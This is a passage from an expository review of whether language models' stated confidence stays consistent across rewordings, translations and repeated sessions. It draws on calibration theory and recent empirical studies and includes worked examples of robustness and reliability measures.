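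Nobody bets against a chatbot in this way, and Skyrms lists philosophers who objected that people rarely meet a sufficiently cunning bettor either. His answer goes back to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, who made the argument before de Finetti. Ramsey's main complaint about someone with incoherent probabilities was that their choice would depend on the form in which the options came, which he thought absurd. The loss to a bettor was only a consequence. On this reading the Dutch book is what Skyrms calls a "dramatic device" for showing that a person has valued one bet in two ways because it came with two descriptions. That applies to a model whether or not any money changes hands. (Coherence also restricts how confidence may change over time, which matters once a conversation brings new information.)

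A harder objection is that a reasoner with limited powers may not notice that two descriptions fit the same thing. "Is 2,027 a prime number?" and "Does 2,027 have no divisor from 2 to 45?" must have the same answer, but someone who hasn't worked out why could reasonably be surer of one than the other. Skyrms concedes that belief is "notoriously non-extensional", meaning it can depend on how a thing is described. He replies that the Dutch book argument needs only equivalences that follow immediately from the logic of "and", "or" and "not", as with the bets on Stewball and Molly.

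That reply doesn't cover everything a user might call rewording. The two ways of asking for Babbage's birthplace are equivalent because of what the words mean, not because of logical connectives such as "and" and "or". But if a model can explain, when a researcher asks, that the two questions are the same, it should give the same confidence for both. The objection does hold for the prime number, where different confidences may show only that the model hasn't done the arithmetic.

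In the classical theory, probabilities are either coherent or not. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, make a different concession to limited reasoners. They point out that no real forecaster gives perfectly consistent figures across runs, and that an election model that gives 48% on one run and 50% on the next still has some value. They therefore measure how much profit a trader could guarantee against the forecaster in a standard kind of artificial market, and count a violation only when this measure is at least 0.01. By their formula, 48% and 50% for the same event score about 0.0004, while the noisy model's 60% and 80% score about 0.05.

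### Coherent without being right, calibrated without knowledge

Coherence concerns how probabilities fit together, and a coherent person can be badly wrong about the world. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that such a person will nevertheless expect to be calibrated. His forecaster gives a probability of rain each day, learns what happened, and updates coherently. Someone then picks a test set of days, by any rule that decides on each day before its weather is known. Let $\pi_k$ be the average forecast on the chosen days up to day $k$, and $p_k$ the share of them on which it rained. If the rule never stops choosing days, the forecaster must give probability one to

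$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0.$$

Choosing the days with a forecast near 30% gives ordinary calibration at 30%. The theorem describes the forecaster's beliefs, not the weather, and Dawid found this disturbing. A coherent forecaster has to dismiss the possibility of lasting miscalibration, however strong the evidence for it, and becomes incoherent by correcting future forecasts in response to a bad record. In a comment published with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane was less troubled, because he thought coherence was a very mild demand. Someone who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and of none on every even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane also doubted that anyone could fully meet the demand, since the forecaster would have to list in advance every event that might ever affect a forecast.

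Dawid's solution was to treat one's probabilities like the output of a statistical system for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it works and adjust or drop when it doesn't. He wrote that the dilemma is harmless for such a system. Language models seem to be similar, because an overseer can rescale the overconfident model's 95% to 60% regardless of what the model outputs about its own record.

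Calibration has the opposite weakness, because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, which chooses the weather to make the forecasts poorly calibrated. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses. Oakes (1985), replying to Dawid, constructed a Nature in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and never matches it. For example, a forecast of 70% makes the real chance 30%. But a forecaster who picks forecasts partly at random can get as close to perfect calibration as desired, whatever the weather.

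Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that some randomized forecasting rule keeps calibration error small over enough days, whatever strategy Nature uses to decide the weather. The number of days is fixed, and the forecaster can choose only from the figures $0, 1/k, 2/k, \dots, 1$. If Nature had to announce its strategy in advance, including any use of chance, the forecaster could calculate each day's probability of rain and round it to the nearest permitted figure. Over enough days, the calibration error would be small. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the forecaster has a randomized strategy that guarantees the same result without knowing Nature's strategy.

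The forecaster in this result learns the outcome after every forecast and uses the record to choose the next forecast. A language model taking a benchmark normally gets no such feedback, so the theorem doesn't suggest that models pass calibration tests this way. It does mean that a good calibration score alone is not evidence of knowledge about the subject.

Foster and Vohra also discuss a stricter test, which checks calibration separately on subsequences of days. Suppose the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days, and the forecast is always a 50% chance of rain. The forecast is calibrated overall, on the odd days and on the even days. But it always rains after two dry days, so the forecast fails a check on only those days. Dawid (1985) showed in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that if two sequences of forecasts both pass his calibration criterion, they must agree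 in the long run. Enough calibration therefore produces consistency over an infinite sequence, but on any finite set of questions the two forecasters may still disagree substantially.

### Calibration in every group

Perhaps consistency is only calibration demanded separately in every context. If the contexts are wordings, the demand is that

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = p, W = w) = p$$

for every wording $w$ and every confidence $p$ that the model states in it. The noisy model fails this, and so does the overconfident one. The calibrated model passes, 20-point differences and all, because the condition compares each wording with the outcomes and never with the other wording.

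*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends the demand to many groups of questions, which may overlap. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, explain the need for it with questions about US state capitals and requests for academic citations in functional analysis. A confidence score could be too low on the capitals and too high on the citations and still be perfectly calibrated over both. A score $f$ is multicalibrated if, in every group $g$ and at every level $p$,

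$$E[\,Y - f \mid f = p,\ g = 1\,] = 0,$$

where $g = 1$ means that the question and answer belong to the group. A weaker condition, group-conditional unbiasedness, asks only that average confidence match accuracy in each group as a whole.

The usual algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest weighted error, moves the scores there to the actual accuracy, and repeats. Each correction lowers the Brier score, apart from small rounding effects. If the groups are the easy and the hard questions, the algorithm changes the flat wording's 70% to 90% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones. After these two corrections, the flat and sharp wordings give the same confidence.

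That worked because someone had chosen the right groups. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) reports a close match to the flat wording in real data. The study used answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its confidence scores came from a separate predictor of whether each answer was correct, already multicalibrated by topic, and not from the model's stated confidence. On held-out computer-security questions where the predictor gave 70–80%, its average score of 76.1% was close to the actual accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% for the other answers, though the predictor had given both groups about 76%. Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% on four question-answering benchmarks,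 compared with topic groups alone.

Fedorova and colleagues note that if each group contained only one question, a multicalibrated predictor would have to give the true probability for every question, so two such predictors could not disagree. But nobody can measure accuracy at that level, and Detommaso and colleagues point out that once the question and answer are fixed, the "probability" of being right may be either 0 or 1.

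There is a less extreme way to make calibration imply consistency, which is to define the groups by the model's own replies. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be its confidences in the same answer under two wordings, and require each to be calibrated even among questions where the other takes a particular value. Then

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C_1 = p,\ C_2 = q)$$

must equal both $p$ and $q$, so $p = q$ wherever the pair occurs. The calibrated model fails at once: where the sharp wording gives 90%, the flat wording gives 70% and the answers are right 90% of the time. Consistency is thus a consequence of calibration, provided that the groups include how the model replied to the other wordings. The reverse doesn't hold, as the overconfident model shows.

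*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) uses much the same idea to settle disagreements between two predictive models. If the models differ substantially on many cases, one can find a large group of cases on which their average predictions also differ. The measured outcomes for that group must then contradict at least one model. Correcting that model lowers its squared error, and repeating the process brings the two models into agreement on almost all cases after a limited number of rounds. Applied to two wordings of a question instead of two models, the procedure uses inconsistency to find where at least one set of figures must be wrong.

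Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. If it rains on a random half of all days, nobody can tell from weather records whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or God fixed every day in advance. Two forecasters who both say 50% already agree, but they may both be missing something that a third would know. The procedure also needs known outcomes. An overseer who cannot check any answers can still see that a model has given both 70% and 90% confidence to the same answer, but cannot use accuracy to decide between them.

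## Confidence when the question or instruction is reworded

The 20-point differences between wordings in the previous section were invented. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models and found that stated confidence barely changed when they reworded the instruction to answer, even on questions where that confidence was far too high. Some researchers who reworded the request for a confidence level or translated the prompt found larger changes.

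### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Robustness is the name that Xia and colleagues give to the score for consistency across prompts from the previous section. Let $c_{im}$ be the confidence in the answer that a model gives to question $i$ under instruction $m$. One instruction is the default, and $I_i$ is the set of instructions whose answers mean the same as the default's answer. Then

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{SD}\,\{c_{im} : m \in I_i\},$$

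where SD is the standard deviation. If the confidences for each question never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, no standard deviation exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, so robustness is at least $1 - \varepsilon/2$. The reverse isn't true. A high average can include a few questions on which the confidence swings widely.

The other two measures keep the prompt fixed and vary the answer. The model answers each question ten times with random sampling, and a judge model, GPT-4o, groups the answers by meaning. Let $L_i$ be the largest group and $S_i$ the smallest. Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidences within $L_i$. For sensitivity, let $D(A,B)$ be the average absolute difference between a confidence from group $A$ and one from group $B$. Then

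$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\,D(L_i, S_i) - D(L_i, L_i)\,\bigr|.$$

Suppose eight replies to the Babbage question say London, four with 90% confidence and four with 80%, and two say Cambridge with 60%. The standard deviation of confidence among the London replies is 0.05, so stability is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Confidence differs by 0.25 on average between a London reply and a Cambridge reply, and by 0.05 between two London replies (counting each reply's comparison with itself), so sensitivity is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20.

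The simulated estimator from the previous section, which used only a question's difficulty, scored zero on sensitivity but did well on ECE and AUROC. In the simulation, difficulty $d$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every answer to a question has probability $1-d$ of being right. The estimator gives $1-d$ as its confidence, so it is calibrated. Its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, only because most right answers come from easy questions and most wrong ones from hard questions.

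Sensitivity has weaknesses too. Another simulated estimator also ignored the answers and gave either 0% or 100% at random, with 100% more likely on easy questions. It scored 0.18 on sensitivity, higher than stated confidence scored on any real dataset, and only its stability score of 0.72 revealed the problem. Sensitivity also doesn't measure whether confidence changes in the right direction. When Xia and colleagues asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, Llama 3.3 70B stated 0% confidence in "Concave lens" and "Concave", which are right, and 100% in "Convex", which is wrong. The model still gets a perfect 1 for both stability and sensitivity on this question.

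### Stated confidence on PopQA

The 11 models were GPT-4o and ten open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. Each answered 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets: SciQ (science exam questions), TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. To measure robustness, Xia and colleagues used ten instructions, such as "Answer the question as short as possible" and "Provide an answer with minimal words for the question". They asked for a stated confidence in a second prompt, after the model had answered. The averages over the models were as follows.

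| Dataset | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Natural Questions | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| PopQA | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

On PopQA, rewording the instruction moved stated confidence by about 2 points, while the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 61 points. The Brier score was 0.59, more than twice the 0.25 that a model would get by always stating 50%. These results are close to those of the invented overconfident model, which stated 95% whatever the wording. Accuracy was nearly 50 points lower on PopQA than on SciQ, and ECE was 46 points higher, which suggests that stated confidence hardly fell as the questions got harder. The sensitivity of 0.07 means that stated confidence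 typically differed by only a few points between different answers to the same question.

Across the four datasets, the sensitivity of stated confidence was only slightly higher when one of the two answers was right and the other wrong (0.089) than when both were right or both were wrong (0.084). The difference was larger for P(True), the token probability of the verdict "True", which had sensitivities of 0.347 and 0.231.

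Several other methods did better than stated confidence on PopQA while looking less robust.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Probe on the last token of the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Probe on the last token of the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

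Stated confidence is the most robust method in this table, but it has the worst ECE and AUROC. The probe on the question has zero sensitivity because it reads the network before the model writes an answer. In that respect it is a real version of the simulated estimator, and it has good calibration and discrimination for the same reason.

Xia and colleagues also used Kendall's $\tau$ to check whether the new measures merely repeat the old ones. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of results that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. ECE and the Brier score had a $\tau$ of 0.64, so they ranked about 82% of pairs the same way, ignoring ties. Sensitivity and AUROC had a $\tau$ of 0.26, or about 63%. Robustness had almost no relation to ECE (−0.10) and a negative one to AUROC (−0.33), so the more robust results tended to be worse at ranking right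 answers above wrong ones. That makes sense if much of the robustness comes from confidence figures that hardly vary. Stability and sensitivity had a strong negative relation (−0.80), so methods that reacted more to a change of meaning also tended to react more to a mere change of words.

### Limits of the robustness score

The ten instructions differ only mildly. All of them ask for a short answer, and the question never changes, so the experiment doesn't cover rewordings of the question, such as asking for Babbage's birthplace instead of where he was born. Xia and colleagues kept the question fixed to avoid introducing ambiguity.

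Robustness also leaves out every instruction that changed the answer. On PopQA, 64% of the instructions remained on average. The default always remains, so about 40% of the other nine changed the answer. The exclusion is reasonable for a measure of confidence in one answer, but it removes the cases that would puzzle a user most. If all nine alternatives change the answer, only one confidence figure is left, its standard deviation is zero, and the question scores as perfectly robust.

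On some questions, stated confidence varies far more than average. One TriviaQA question asks which element is named after figures in Greek mythology and has the symbol Ti. Mistral Large (123 billion parameters) gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions but stated 100% confidence under five of them and 0% under the other five. Xia and colleagues used greedy decoding in this test, so random sampling shouldn't explain the difference. Average robustness on TriviaQA was 0.985, and a standard deviation can't exceed 0.5 on this scale, so at most 3% of the results can vary this much, but the average doesn't help an overseer who happens to ask one of those questions.

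The two-step procedure also favours stated confidence, because if a reworded instruction produces the same answer, the model then receives a nearly identical request for its confidence. Xia and colleagues suggest this explains the high score, and they tested it by rewording the second prompt instead. Of their seven versions, three asked for a probability on different scales, two asked for "confidence" or "certainty" instead of "probability", and two had the model choose from 13 phrases between "Almost No Chance" and "Almost Certain". Robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, meaning the average standard deviation rose from 1.4 to 8.7 points.

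Some of that increase comes from converting phrases to numbers. The highest phrase, "Almost Certain", counts as 95%, so a model that chose the top of every scale would still have a standard deviation of about 2 points. Larger models gave more consistent figures across the seven versions. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had more trouble, especially when the phrases were given as lettered options.

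### Five prompt variants on small models

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, changed more of the prompt. They paraphrased it, reordered the instructions, added three worked examples, changed the output format or framed the task implicitly. Their main results on confidence come from five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with 500 examples for each combination of model, dataset and prompt variant. As in the previous study, they asked each model for its confidence in a follow-up prompt.

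On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of token probability | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

These figures imply that the models' stated confidence averaged roughly 85% to 98%. Llama's token probabilities were close to its accuracy, so they were a far better guide to its chances of being right than the confidence it stated. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for confidence as a percentage instead of a decimal, stated confidence still exceeded accuracy for every model, and the gap changed by less than 10 points for four of the five. On four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often about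 as well calibrated as token probability, or better.

The results are averages over prompt variants, so they don't show how the confidence in a particular answer changed. But accuracy did depend on the wording. On a sentiment task, Mistral 7B was 50 points more accurate under the best wording than under the worst. If it had stated the same average confidence under both, it could have been calibrated for at most one.

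With the paraphrased prompt, Mistral 7B's replies to the confidence question often contained no number that the researchers' software could read. Only 1 reply in 500 contained a readable number on the sentiment task, and only 3 and 23 in 500 did on two other datasets. Three of the other prompt variants produced readable numbers at least 80% of the time in 12 of 15 cases. Pooling the variants would give a moderate readable share of 60% to 70%. A calibration score calculated from the readable replies would leave out the rest without showing the omission. For those unreadable replies, a system that sends answers to a reviewer when confidence is below a threshold would have no number to compare with the threshold.

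### Rewording the request for a confidence

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test on two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. Each model first answered 99 trivia questions. The researchers then held each answer fixed and asked for the probability that it was correct, using an original prompt, a paraphrase, and a reversed version that asked for the probability that it was incorrect. They subtracted the reversed version's probability from 100%.

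Compared with the original prompt, the paraphrase changed DeepSeek's figures by 8.4 points on average and Claude's by 5.3. The reversed question changed DeepSeek's by 4.3 points and Claude's by 6.6. Most figures were far from any plausible threshold, but with a cut-off at 80%, between 4 and 9 of the 99 answers would have switched sides when the wording changed. About as many changed by at least 20 points. Claude ran at its provider's default temperature, so random variation may account for some of its changes, whereas DeepSeek gave its confidences at temperature zero.

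The timing of the request also mattered. DeepSeek's ECE was 0.029 when it gave its confidence together with the answer, and 0.133 when it was asked afterwards with the original follow-up prompt. In the second case, it stated 78% confidence on average but was right 91% of the time. Claude's ECE differed less, at 0.048 with the answer and 0.075 afterwards. The comparison is tentative because the models made only eight or nine mistakes each. Still, both were right about nine times in ten, and their results differ greatly from the consistent overconfidence that Xia and colleagues found on PopQA.

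Changing the form of the request can affect measured confidence much more. Ghosh and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, measuring confidence with a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing. They specified in advance that the rank correlations between them should be at least 0.60 if all three measured the same thing. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices. The models stated 90% or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed on 27% of those questions when offered the choice. Under the scoring rule they were given, a model that really had a 90% chance of being right should always answer.

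This can be true even of a model with a robustness score near 1. If a model states 90% to 100% confidence for nearly everything, its figures have a small standard deviation across prompts, but their order is mostly noise. Such models are common. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage. The standard deviation makes such a model look good, and only the rank correlation would show an overseer that its figures can't be used to sort the answers.

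Some evidence suggests that this kind of overconfidence comes more from the model than from any one phrasing. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified internal components that inflate stated confidence in Qwen2.5 3B on PopQA, then repeated the search with three other versions of the confidence question. Six to eight of the ten most important components were the same each time.

The answer format still affects the probabilities that current models give. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models for the probability of everyday hypotheses, either as a single number or as five weighted estimates, which he then averaged. The five-estimate format reduced the share of probabilities at the ends of the scale by 6.5 to 39 percentage points in all 15 configurations, including ones with OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Part of this reduction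 is probably arithmetic, since an average is at the end of the scale only if every estimate with nonzero weight is there too. The probabilities also concern events in the world, and a model's confidence in its own answers might respond differently.

### Paraphrasing and translating the question

Paraphrasing a question often changes a model's answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models chose at least two different answers across paraphrases in 15% to 30% of cases. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tests each question with 30 paraphrases combined with four instructions, and also examines how stable the responses are. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) looked at the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice options. Across paraphrases of the same sentence, the average correlation between these probabilities was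 below 0.2 in every model except a Qwen base model, where it was above 0.7. These are token probabilities, so confidence stated as a percentage might behave differently.

Translation is a more drastic rewording. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) gave 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in seven languages. They measured confidence using token probabilities, agreement among samples, stated percentages and stated phrases. Averaged over these measures, calibration was best in English, and the difference was statistically significant for every other language except French. Lower accuracy explains only part of the difference, because language was still associated with calibration after they controlled for accuracy. Stated percentages were the worst calibrated of the four measures,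 and some were below 25% on four-option questions, where guessing has a 25% chance of being right.

So an answer's confidence is likely to be less trustworthy in Hindi than in English. But ECE is an average, so two languages could have the same ECE even if confidence on individual questions differed greatly between them, as it did between the two wordings for the invented calibrated model.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, kept the question and answer fixed and translated only the instruction that asks whether the answer is true. They tested ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in six languages and measured confidence with P(True). Accuracy can't change in this design, so any change in ECE must come from the confidence. The language of the instruction shifted average ECE by up to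 0.04 and AUROC by up to 0.02. These shifts are small compared with the ECE itself, which was between 0.27 and 0.37.

Confidence in individual answers could change far more. One correct French answer got a P(True) of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. Yeom and colleagues give this as an illustration, not a typical case. They left the words "True" and "False" in English in every version, which may have contributed to the differences. Like Mistral's figures for titanium, the example shows how little we can learn about a single answer from an average.

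### Whether "fairly certain" keeps its meaning

Models can also state their confidence in phrases, and a phrase has no fixed probability. That need not matter. If answers with "fairly certain" were right 65% of the time on every subject, an overseer could learn to read the phrase as 65%. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. For a phrase $W$, a dataset $D$ and a model $M$, they defined

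$$\text{Conf}(W, D, M) = \frac{\text{right answers containing } W}{\text{all answers containing } W}.$$

For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Of those answers, 20 were right, so the phrase has a value of 64.5%.

They calculated these values on the training questions of seven datasets, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and law, and used them as confidences on test questions. The average calibration error was 8.2 points when the test questions came from the same dataset as the values, and 17.7 points when they came from a different one. Percentages that the models stated directly had an error of 16.6 points. The comparison favours the phrases, because their values were based on measured accuracy while the percentages were used as stated. Even so, phrases did worse than percentages for six of the seven models when the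 values came from a different dataset.

The accuracy of answers given with a particular confidence phrase depended mostly on the difficulty of the dataset. Its correlation with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset was 0.76 on average, so the model used the same phrase on easy and hard questions but was correct less often on the hard ones. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also varied, with an average rank correlation between datasets of only 0.21. If answers with "quite certainly" were more accurate than answers with "probably" in one dataset, they often weren't in another.

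Chance could explain some of this, since Liu, Zong and colleagues included phrases that appeared as few as ten times, and a value based on ten answers can easily be 15 points off. But the results were similar when they required at least 100 uses. The more accurate models were also more consistent, although none came close to a stable vocabulary. The best rank correlation was 0.37, for Qwen2.5 32B.

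How confident an answer seems also depends on the reader. Terranova and colleagues showed crowdworkers hedged answers in their own language and asked how likely the AI seemed to consider each answer. The average range was 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers in each language, so some of the difference may come from the wording rather than the readers.

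## Confidence when the same question is asked again in a new session

When a user repeats a question word for word in a new session, a change in confidence can't come from the wording. In the Babbage example, the same prompt produced 80% confidence in one session and 65% in another. The cause could be random sampling, tiny numerical differences in the computation, information the system had stored about the user, or a model update between sessions.

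Psychologists say a questionnaire has good test–retest reliability if people get similar scores when they take it again, and good parallel-forms reliability if they get similar scores on two versions of it. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, adapts both ideas to language models. Test–retest reliability becomes consistency across independent runs of one prompt with the same settings, and parallel-forms reliability becomes consistency across prompts that mean the same. For confidence, these are repeat stability and rewording robustness. A model can do better on one than on the other. For example, the AI judge in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) changed none of its decisions over 96 repeated requests, but it changed 4 of 48 when the researchers paraphrased the grading instructions.

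### Four sources of variation

Random sampling alone can change the confidence a model states from one session to the next. If a model gives "80" a probability of 0.6 and "65" a probability of 0.4, users will see 80% confidence in about six sessions out of ten. Researchers can remove this randomness with greedy decoding, which means setting the temperature (the amount of randomness) to zero, so any variation that remains must have another cause.

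Some variation usually remains because computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, since rounding discards each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several people's requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can change the order of the additions. The computation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't choose which batch their request joins. The differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that they can change which token the model chooses when the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied.

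Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They ran prompts 50 times in batches of 2 to 16. Token probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, and more so in larger batches. The reason is how a model converts scores to probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, whose scores are $z_1$ and $z_2$, the probability of the first is

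$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}.$$

If rounding adds 0.1 to the difference between the scores, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, but one of 99% rises only to 99.1%. But a rounding difference could still change stated confidence by 10 points, even at temperature zero, if "80" and "90" are almost equally probable as the next token. Fu and colleagues didn't measure stated confidence, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

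Researchers who run a model themselves can remove the effect of other people's requests by sending each prompt alone. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) does this to study another numerical effect, which arises when a server reuses computations stored from an earlier request. Customers of a commercial service can't isolate their prompts this way, and Lin advises them to repeat their prompts even at temperature zero. Lin also warns about software that saves a model's reply and returns it whenever the same prompt arrives, which would make any model look perfectly stable. Adding a unique identifier to each prompt avoids this, but the prompts are then not quite identical.

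Chat products may also store information about the user and add it to later conversations. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that such histories can pull factual answers towards the user's earlier statements, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. Memory can also hide variation when one person repeats a question. In *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, an engineering leader found that memory made answers in separate sessions "artificially consistent", and turned it off. Researchers can avoid the effects of memory by using a provider's programming interface (API) instead of its chat website, or measure them by comparing sessions with memory on and off.

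Silent updates are the hardest source of variation to control, and Lin considers them the greatest threat to reproducibility. Some providers let customers request an exact model version, and OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with each reply to help customers notice changes (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of test items after any change of model or settings and checking whether agreement and calibration have changed. That comparison needs a baseline, because repeated answers differ even when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gets this baseline from a "null test", which compares two independent samples from the same model.

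### Estimating repeat stability

Suppose a researcher asks a model five questions, each in four new sessions, and the model gives the same answer to a question every time. The stated confidences, in percent, are invented for this example.

| Question | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage's birthplace | 80 | 65 | 85 | 70 | 75 | 83.3 |
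| B | 95 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 16.7 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 85 | 95 | 90 | 16.7 |
| D | 60 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 65 | 166.7 |
| E | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 66.7 |

The average of the last column, 70, estimates the within-question variance, which comes only from asking again. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 8.4 points. The five averages have a variance of 337.5, but part of that is also noise, since an average of four figures still has a noise variance of 70/4 = 17.5. Subtracting this leaves a between-question variance of 320. The reliability coefficient, known as the intraclass correlation, is the between-question share of the total:

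$$\text{reliability} = \frac{320}{320 + 70} = 0.82.$$

About 82% of the variance in a single stated confidence comes from differences between questions, and 18% from differences between sessions. Five questions are too few for a precise estimate, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the 82% figure runs from about 50% to 98%.

Averaging four sessions raises the reliability to 320/337.5, or 0.95. By the variance identity given earlier, the noise in a single session adds only 0.007 to the expected Brier score, but it can change an individual decision. If an overseer accepts answers at 75% confidence or more, the answer about Babbage passes in two sessions and goes to a reviewer in the other two. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) has a betting result similar to the variance identity. The profit that a trader could guarantee from a model's averaged forecasts is never higher than the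 average of the profits from the separate forecasts.

The coefficient depends on how much the model's confidence differs between questions, as well as on the noise between sessions. A model whose confidence has a standard deviation of only 2 points between sessions has a within-question variance of 4. If it gives nearly the same confidence to every question, the between-question variance might also be 4, and its reliability would be 0.5. This model is much steadier than the one in the table, but its figures are less useful for telling which answers it is surer of. The overconfident model that always states 95% has no variance of either kind, so its coefficient is undefined. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the within-question variance along with the coefficient when testing AI agents.

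Published coefficients mostly concern outputs other than confidence, and they vary widely.

- *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two AI judges score answers to 29 questions 50 times. Reliability was between 0.58 and 0.77, and 45% of the variance in scores was within questions.
- *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked models to predict the survey answers of 340 people, ten times each. Reliability was 0.60 and 0.77 on two survey questions for GPT-5.4-mini, but at least 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.
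- *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected 6,075 forecasts three times each and found that about 96% of the variance was between forecasts.

The closest evidence on stated confidence is Xia and colleagues' stability score, which implies an average standard deviation of at most about 2 points between replies with the same meaning. Their models gave similar confidences to nearly everything, so the low variation doesn't mean the reliability coefficient would be high.

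### Stable confidence in different answers

In the worked example, the answers stayed the same while the confidence changed, but the reverse can also happen. Suppose a user asks in five sessions when a little-known actor was born, and the model answers 1978, 1980, 1983, 1986 and 1990, each with 90% confidence. The stated confidence is stable, but at most one of the five answers can be right. A study would need to record both the answers and the percentages to show that the model expressed high confidence in conflicting answers.

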